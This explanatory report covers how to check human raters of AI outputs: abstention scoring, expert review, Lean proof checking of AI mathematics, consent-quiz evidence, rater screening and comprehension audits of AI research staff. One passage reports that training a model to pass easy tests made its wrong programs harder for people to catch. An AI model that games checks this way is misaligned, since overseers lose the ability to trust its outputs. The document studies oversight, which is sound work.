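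Payment affects how often raters abstain. If they earn nothing for abstaining, they have a reason to guess, and if they earn as much as for a careful rating, they have a reason to avoid hard work. One solution is to mix in items with gold labels and give raters 1 point for a correct rating, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If a rater has a chance p of being right, then:

expected points for rating = p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

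If a correct rating earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, raters can expect to gain from rating only when they are more than 75% sure. Reducing the penalty to 1 point would lower that threshold to 50%, which would hardly discourage guessing between two answers. No scoring rule will stop a rater who is confidently wrong, though. Someone who believes that longer answers are right 90% of the time will expect to gain by choosing the longer one.

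The rating form should keep "I can't judge this" separate from "these are equally good". The company can then see which topics get the most "I can't judge this" answers and hire people who know those subjects.

### Sending items to experts

The last row of the table has the best total, but experts are expensive. If an ordinary rating costs $1 and an expert one costs $10, the ratings cost $1,000 without experts and $4,600 with them (600 × $1 + 400 × $10). The extra $3,600 buys the company 160 more correct labels than coin flips would, at $22.50 each. The company also has to wait longer for the ratings, and there may be no expert for some questions.

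A company that can't afford this could send experts only the abstentions where a wrong answer might seriously hurt someone, and leave the rest unlabeled. It should also send them a few items on which raters did not abstain, because a rater with a misconception won't ask for help. Experts need to be able to abstain too. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study often disagreed, and a cardiologist may know little about a rare kidney disease.

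For overseers, the main drawback is delay, because they can usually hold an action they can't judge until an expert has looked at it. But if every unfamiliar command waits an hour for a specialist, overseers will be tempted to approve commands they don't understand, as many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already do with code.

### Splitting an item into parts

Sometimes a rater can judge most of an item and needs help with only one part. In the made-up drug comparison, the rater can see whether each answer deals with the user's plan to take drug Y for two weeks, and which answer is easier to follow. The rater needs a pharmacist only to explain how repeated doses affect the level of drug X. The pharmacist can explain this once, and the company can share the explanation with every rater who sees a question about those two drugs. This could be much cheaper than asking a pharmacist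 to judge every answer.

Small errors add up when a verdict depends on several parts. If raters judge each of five parts correctly 95% of the time, and their errors on different parts are independent, they will get all five right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

A mistake can also lie in the reasoning that connects the parts of an answer. In the drug example, the dangerous answer was that X and Y can be taken together because they act on different parts of the body. A rater who checks where each drug acts will find both statements true. The mistake is in concluding from those facts that the combination is safe, so someone has to judge that step as well.

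Splitting also requires a form with a separate field for each part. If the form allows only one overall choice, a rater who understands the style but not the medicine will probably choose based on style, and nobody will be able to tell this from the data.

### Letting a program check

The best alternative, where one exists, is a check that requires no judgment. The clearest example is in mathematics, where AI systems now write long, difficult proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software can check them. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a computer checks every step of a formal proof against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A person who can't follow the argument can still find out whether it is valid.

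Until recently, formalizing most proofs took too much work. According to Hales, writing a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The same month, OpenAI's AI proved that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time under an outside force. Formalizing and checking that proof took another 17 hours, and anyone can repeat the check without trusting OpenAI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

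Checking a proof in Lean catches errors that readers might miss. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

Running the check can itself take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post's author ran out of computer memory trying to check it. The check ran after Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

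An unsound proof can also get past the software. According to Xena, Lean has had a bug that allowed this and could have others. A more ordinary risk is that the code assumes something it should have proved. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a safeguard against this, a Lean command that lists every axiom, or unproved assumption, that a theorem depends on. The paper reports that its main theorems use only the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematics library.

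### Understanding what was proved

Even a valid proof may not prove what its readers think it does. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as properly written, and only a reader who knows the convention will see the problem.

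Anyone who tried to prove the statement would expose that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is true but weaker than advertised is harder to catch, because its proof will pass. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

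OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows how much work an AI output can leave for people. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's AI proved that its pure quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. The written proof was 1,147 pages long. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that a committee of five physicists planned to release the Lean version first and the written proof later.

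In its November 25 account of the review, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee writes that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

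Most of this work was on definitions. Three weeks earlier, Douglas and colleagues had stated that they were checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the written one. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which no proof checker would have revealed.

The committee then released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked each item "unassessed", and listed the problems it already knew about. This is a good model for recording an abstention, because people can use the material without mistaking its release for approval.

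Reading the statement takes far less time than reading the proof, but it can still be a lot of work. A Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate definitions.

One remedy is to keep what people must read as short as possible. In *Robust Passive Quantum Memory in Three Dimensions, Part I* (2026), Gemini 4 did most of the detailed reasoning, and the author put the main claims in a separate file that uses only minimal definitions. Lean checks the proofs of those claims. An appendix explains what the check covers, and some background and secondary results appear only in the written paper. A short statement of what a program has and has not checked could help raters in the same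 way.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mechanical proofs miss the point of mathematics. In their view, people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing it, and a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the limited human attention this requires. This is a weak objection to using such proofs for ratings. A rater has to know which answer is correct, and a valid proof of the right statement settles that even if nobody learns anything from it. But the point about attention still applies, because someone has to read the statements, and AI can now produce them faster than people can check them.

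Most of what raters judge can't be proved in Lean, but other mechanical checks leave the same kind of gap. Tests show only that a program passes them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training a model to pass the two easiest tests made it harder for people to catch its incorrect programs. In the drug example, a database lookup could correctly show that a single dose of Y is safe, but someone would still have to notice that the user plans to take it for two weeks.

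## Checking comprehension across a whole pipeline

Even when a program can check part of an item, the rater has to understand the rest. Checking whether they do takes someone several minutes, and a large rating project can involve thousands of raters and millions of judgments. Consent researchers have faced a similar problem since studies began enrolling people through websites and phone apps, where no staff member is present to notice that someone looks puzzled.

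### Consent quizzes for thousands of people

Moving consent onto a screen doesn't seem to harm comprehension. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, a review of 35 studies with 13,281 participants, concludes that people understood trials better with electronic consent than with paper. Electronic consent also took longer, possibly because people engaged more with the material.

Many of these studies use a quiz in place of a conversation. Moore, Tassé and colleagues (2017), in *Consent Processes for Mobile App Mediated Research*, examined 26 research apps. Nine sent people back to the start of the consent process if they got too many answers wrong. More often, the quiz was meant to teach, and people who made a mistake saw the correct information.

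The Harvard Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' genomes and health data without promising them privacy, so its entrance exam is unusually strict. Applicants get a study guide, but they must answer every question correctly and repeat each part until they do (Ball, Bobe and colleagues, 2014, *Harvard Personal Genome Project*).

People opened 2,294 accounts between June 2012 and December 2013. Half of them enrolled, and another 674 stopped at the exam. Since 90% of those who passed enrolled, roughly 1,270 people must have passed, or about 65% of those who reached the exam. Some of the other 35% may have stopped because they read the study guide and decided not to put their genome online, not because they failed. That is a good outcome for a consent process, but it makes the dropout rate a poor measure of comprehension.

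Ball and colleagues also have some evidence from after enrolment. In 2013, other researchers used the project's public data to study how to identify participants, and nobody withdrew because of it. How people react when a risk becomes real is arguably better evidence of understanding than a quiz score. But some participants may not have heard about the study, and withdrawing does little to protect someone whose data are already public. Of the nine people who had given a reason for leaving since 2010, five mentioned privacy worries that had developed after they joined.

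*All of Us*, a US government program that aims to collect health data from at least a million people, uses its quiz mainly to teach. *Implementing a universal informed consent process* (Doerr, Grayson and colleagues, 2019) explains that the questions target common mistakes such as the therapeutic misconception. *Assessment of the All of Us research program's informed consent process* (Doerr, Moore and colleagues, 2020) reports results for nearly 250,000 participants. More than 95% correctly answered questions about the difference between the program and medical care, voluntary participation, and the right to withdraw. Participants were less sure about the risk to their privacy.

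These results are much better than the roughly 75% that Tam and colleagues found for understanding of voluntariness and withdrawal in clinical trials. This may be partly because participants took the quiz straight after reading the material. Even so, an error rate just under 5% would mean that about 12,000 people got a question wrong. In a small companion study, people with very low health literacy did not know many of the words common in consent forms, or defined them differently.

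Strict quizzes can also drive people away. Radin, Steinhubl and colleagues (2018), in *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program*, describe an app that made anyone who failed a short quiz repeat the whole consent process. Of the 6,558 people who started the quiz, 2,186 failed it, and only 3,777 eventually passed. Some were probably just trying out the app, so the researchers can't say how many real applicants they lost. They suggest explaining each wrong answer instead, which would be closer to teach-back. They also suggest recording which questions people get wrong, since a question many people fail may mean the consent material explains that point badly.

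### What a second attempt can hide

Nearly everyone passes a comprehension quiz if they can try again, but a later pass may not mean the same as an early one. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) analysed quizzes that 1,835 people took during a three-year trial of tuberculosis prevention in Botswana. To join, they had to answer at least 16 of 20 true-or-false questions correctly. Those who failed discussed the trial with a nurse and tried once more. 80% passed on the first try and another 19% on the second.

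When participants took the quiz again, a few months to about two years later, only 63% passed. Nurses went over the material with them, and the pass rate rose to 72% on the next quiz and 76% on the one after that.

People who had needed two attempts to join had 0.4 times the odds of passing the next quiz, compared with people who had passed at once. Given the overall pass rate of 63%, that means roughly 45% of them passed, compared with 67% of the others. Learning the answers for the second attempt could explain the gap, as could differences in education. In either case, a company that lets raters retake an entry test should keep their first score, because the final "pass" doesn't show who needed a second attempt.

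Guessing also made the test easier to pass than the pass mark suggests. Someone who knows 12 of the answers and guesses the other eight needs four correct guesses to pass, and has a 64% chance of getting them. With two attempts, the chance rises to 87%. People could also pass without understanding a whole topic. About 65% correctly answered whether they would know if they were taking a sugar pill. After the usual correction for guessing, that means only about 30% knew the answer.

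The quiz contained a serious mistake. One statement in English said that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage, but the Setswana translation said that it would help protect the liver, which changed the correct answer from true to false. The researchers found the error only when they analysed the data, after 866 people had taken their first quiz in Setswana. Until then, staff had presumably been giving a point to people who wrongly believed that the medicine protected the liver. A wrong gold label in a rating project would similarly count against the raters who were right.

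People can get a perfect score on a comprehension quiz and still misunderstand the study. *mPower*, a Parkinson's disease study that people joined through a phone app, required applicants to answer all five quiz questions correctly but let them try as often as they liked. Doerr, Truong and colleagues (2017), in *Formative Evaluation of Participant Experience With Mobile eConsent*, read the comments that enrolled participants later sent through the app. One participant asked whether the activities helped with Parkinson's, though the app only tracks symptoms. Another planned to take a couple of months off "if that's permissible", although two of the five questions had been about the right to skip activities or leave.

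Everyone who wrote a comment had passed the quiz, but about half of the people without Parkinson's whose comments the researchers could use raised questions or concerns about their role in the study, which the consent material had explained. We can't tell from these comments how common misunderstanding was, because most participants didn't write any, and some who did may have forgotten what they once knew.

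### How rating projects screen and monitor people

Rating projects have their own ways of checking people on a large scale. All of them are useful, but none directly measures comprehension.

| Check | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | The rater could do this type of task on the day of the test | The rater may do worse later or on other types of task |
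| Items with gold labels | The rater's choices match known answers | The rater may be right out of habit, or fail on items that nobody has settled |
| Attention check | The rater looked at the item | The rater may have read it without understanding it |
| Agreement between raters | Another batch of ratings would probably look similar | The raters may share a misunderstanding |

Passing an entry test does not guarantee that raters will judge answers correctly. The raters on Wen and colleagues' reading task had all passed one, but they still approved most of the wrong answers the model gave after RLHF.

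Gold labels allow a company to keep testing people while they work, but the results accumulate slowly. If a rater judges 50 items a week and 5% of them have gold labels, collecting ten results takes a month. If the company requires eight correct answers out of ten, a rater who is right 80% of the time will still fail about 32% of the time, while someone who guesses between two options will pass about 5% of the time. A failing score is therefore better used as a reason to look more closely than as grounds for dismissal. Raters may also learn to recognize gold items that they see repeatedly.

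In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both attention checks and a measure of consistency. They asked 12 students and researchers to compare AI answers that differed in where an advertisement appeared. For each pair, raters had to say which version placed the ad earlier and copy out the ad's text. The team collected new ratings to replace any that failed either check.

Copying a sentence proves that a rater found it, which was probably enough here because most of the questions were about taste. The researchers had also removed conversations too specialized for ordinary raters to judge. That is sensible in a study of advertising, but a company that wants to improve its model's medical answers can't leave out medical questions.

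To measure consistency, Ai and colleagues randomly divided the conversations into two halves and estimated from each half how much raters favored each of four ad positions. If r is the correlation between the two sets of estimates, then:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

This formula corrects for each half containing only half the data. The reliabilities ranged from 0.952 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The lowest corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91 between the halves. More conversations of the same kind would therefore probably lead to the same conclusions about ad positions.

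But the researchers divided the conversations, not the raters, so the same 12 people judged both halves. If all 12 had misunderstood a question in the same way, the mistake would have appeared in both halves and the reliability would still have been high. Dividing the raters into two groups would reveal misunderstandings that only some of them had, but not one they all shared.

No published project, including this one, appears to have tested raters' comprehension by asking them to explain the outputs they judged and then grading their explanations.

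### When an AI tool answers the check

All these checks assume the rater is the one answering. The developer survey by Wu and colleagues shows how hard this is to guarantee. It paid $6 and attracted 583 submissions, of which the researchers kept 203. They excluded 27 for failing attention checks and five because the respondent openly identified as a bot or language model. They excluded far more, 251, for finishing in under 13 minutes, when the median time in a pilot had been 24.

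Wu and colleagues then examined 38 suspicious responses by hand and rejected seven. One respondent had given the same rating to every item in five separate tables and had begun a written answer with "A strong survey response would be:". An AI tool appears to have written this answer, and the response had passed both attention checks and a question asking whether the respondent was human. Wu and colleagues cite other research showing that AI agents can pass attention checks and write humanlike answers. They did not test this themselves, and we can't infer from one careless case how many people used AI more carefully and went undetected.

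Written comprehension tests are probably just as vulnerable. A current model could easily answer the three questions about drugs X and Y from the earlier section on testing, and a rater could paste the answers without reading them. A live conversation is harder to fake, but someone has to conduct it.

Raters who use a model to help them with a test may also use one to help with the ratings, and the company would then be paying for a model's preferences and recording them as human ones. Ai and colleagues gave their comparisons to eight leading models. When they swapped the order of the two answers, even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their decisions. The models often disagreed with each other, and the ad positions they preferred differed systematically from those the human raters preferred.

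### Using a model to mark explanations

A company could also use a language model to mark raters' explanations, which would remove most of the cost of open questions. The advertising study is only indirect evidence for this, because choosing the better ad position is a matter of preference, whereas a marker can check an explanation against a list of essential points. Marking should be easier, but nobody appears to have measured how well models mark raters' explanations of AI outputs.

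An imperfect marker can still be good enough to estimate how many raters misunderstand. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 explanations reveal a real misunderstanding. The model catches 80 of them but also fails 90 of the 900 good explanations. It reports 170 failures, or 17%, when the true rate is 10%. If experts have marked a sample of the same explanations, the company can estimate how often the model makes each kind of mistake and correct for it:

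true failure rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is right. But the company still doesn't know which of the 170 raters really misunderstood, and more than half of them did not. It would be unfair to exclude them before a person reads their explanations.

Wu and colleagues followed a similar rule. They had GPT-5.6 look for suspicious survey responses in two passes, but used the results only to decide which responses people should examine. One pass found nothing that simpler rules had missed, and the other added five cases.

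### Comprehension audits for research staff

A company could examine a few people thoroughly instead of giving everyone a short quiz. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for staff at leading AI companies, where AI reportedly writes at least three-quarters of new code. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, much of which AI may have done, to find out whether they understand it. The proposal builds on the minimum level of understanding that Lin and colleagues called for, and adds grades and penalties. Nobody has tried it yet, and it concerns research staff, not raters.

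An audit would go through four stages:

1. *Selection.* Auditors choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a change to how the company trains a model, or a new dataset. They pick some at random, and others because the work is important or there are signs that nobody looked at it closely. They prepare without telling the staff responsible.
2. *Oral examination.* The staff get too little notice to catch up on what they never understood. They then answer questions for perhaps 90 minutes about what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers, and must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
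3. *Grading.* The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person has to give an adequate answer. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the process, and good familiarity with the results. It does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because experts in general can't do this either.
4. *Consequences.* A conditional pass comes with a deadline for filling the gap. After a failure, the company must pause the release of everything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw what it has already released. Staff can appeal, and should face no personal penalty.

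In the paper's two fictional cases, auditors grade comprehension, not the quality of the research. One team explains its overall design well but fails when a follow-up question exposes a gap. Another took a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because it understands the whole system, including the part it put off.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining oversight in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention but doesn't prove it, because a reviewer who leaves two comments on a 300-line change instead of a 100-line one cuts the rate by two-thirds without necessarily being less careful.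 Among changes without signs of AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%.

The proposal could be useful for ratings because a new dataset counts as a contribution. Auditors could ask the staff who accepted a set of ratings how they established the gold labels, how many wrong outputs their raters approve, and what happens to a rating when the rater reports not understanding the item. If the staff can't answer, their mistakes could affect thousands of raters who follow the same instructions.

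### How many audits it takes to find a failure

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many contributions to sample. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit (in earlier sections, f was the rate of false approvals). If auditors choose n contributions at random, then:

chance that all of them pass = (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one failure is 1 minus this. Setting that chance equal to a target d and solving for n gives:

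n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

With a failure rate of 10% and a target of 90%, n = ln(0.10)/ln(0.90) = 21.9, so it takes 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers for other cases:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

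The formula assumes auditors recognize every failure they see. If they catch only half, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%, and they need 45 audits instead of 22. With only 22, their chance of finding at least one failure drops to about 68%. Nobody knows what share real auditors would catch, so 22 is best treated as a minimum.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the failure rate is 10%, even perfect auditors will find no failures in 22 audits about one time in ten. If they find one, they will know that failures happen but have only a rough idea of how often.

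### What audits would cost, and the objections

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. That comes to roughly 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the time to introduce the auditors to the company. A leading AI company could easily spare this time, but auditing 400 individual ratings in the same way would take about 18,000 auditor hours. Audits are therefore suitable only for decisions that a lot of other work depends on.

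Bodkin and colleagues argue that people still need to understand the work even if another AI can review it, because nobody has shown AI review to be good enough to replace human understanding. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but we also don't know whether teams who pass comprehension audits build safer systems.

Staff might also cram for the audit. In the teach-back studies, most people who failed at first could answer correctly after a single explanation, so a few days' notice may be enough to learn a simple contribution, though a large system would be harder to learn in a hurry. The auditors' main defense is to ask follow-up questions and look for records of what the team understood when it approved the work.

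Keeping the auditors independent is harder. Most AI companies choose who evaluates them, and an auditor who depends on a company for income or access has a reason not to block its next release. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law that requires external audits and doesn't let the company pick the auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but not to having them test what staff understand.

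Audits might also turn engineers into scapegoats for systems that nobody could follow at the pace management demanded. To prevent this, the proposal makes the company responsible for fixing the problem and forbids retaliation. The ban on retaliation may be hard to enforce, because managers will know whose answers delayed a release.

A pilot could answer some of these questions, such as how much audits cost and whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. But as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were bad at detecting ignorance. One solution would be to secretly include in the audit a few people who had studied a summary of a project but never worked on it. If they passed too, the audit would be too easy. Planted errors serve the same purpose in a test for raters.

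### Estimating a failure rate or certifying each rating

For ordinary ratings, a company would need a much shorter check, such as a few questions about the output a rater has just judged. Suppose it collects 100,000 ratings a week from 2,000 raters, across 20 types of task, and each check takes five minutes.

| What the company checks each week | Checks | Hours | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
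| Every rating | 100,000 | About 8,300 | Whether each rating passed |
| 400 random ratings of each type of task | 8,000 | About 670 | The failure rate for each type |
| One random rating from each rater | 2,000 | About 170 | The overall failure rate, and a first hint about each rater |
| 400 random ratings | 400 | About 33 | The overall failure rate |

Checking everything would take more than 200 people working full time, whereas one person could check the sample of 400 in a week. If 40 of those 400 fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10%. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

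1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.029

The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%. This range would hardly change if the company collected ten million ratings instead of 100,000, because precision depends mainly on the size of the sample.

That is accurate enough to show whether new instructions have helped or a new model's outputs are harder to follow. But it leaves almost all of the individual ratings unchecked. If 10% of that week's ratings would fail the check, 10,000 of them came from people who didn't understand what they were judging. The company has found 40 of those, and the other 9,960 are still in its data.

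The way the company draws the sample also matters:

- *It should include many different raters.* Suppose the 400 checks cover only 40 people, ten each, and a person who misunderstands one item misunderstands them all. The checks are then worth no more than 40 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from about 3 points to 9.
- *Raters should not know in advance which ratings the company will check.* Otherwise they may take more care over those than over the rest.
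- *Extra checks on risky tasks need a correction.* Suppose 5% of ratings are about medicine, but they get half the checks. If 30% of the medical ratings fail and 5% of the others do, the plain average is 17.5%. The true overall rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 6%.

A company can do more with the result if the failures have something in common. If most of the 40 came from questions about drug interactions, the company could remove that week's ratings on the subject from the training data and have pharmacists redo them. If most came from a few raters, it could check more of their work. But if the failures are spread evenly over people and subjects, the sample doesn't help locate the other 9,960, and the company has to choose between using the data as they are and paying for more checks.
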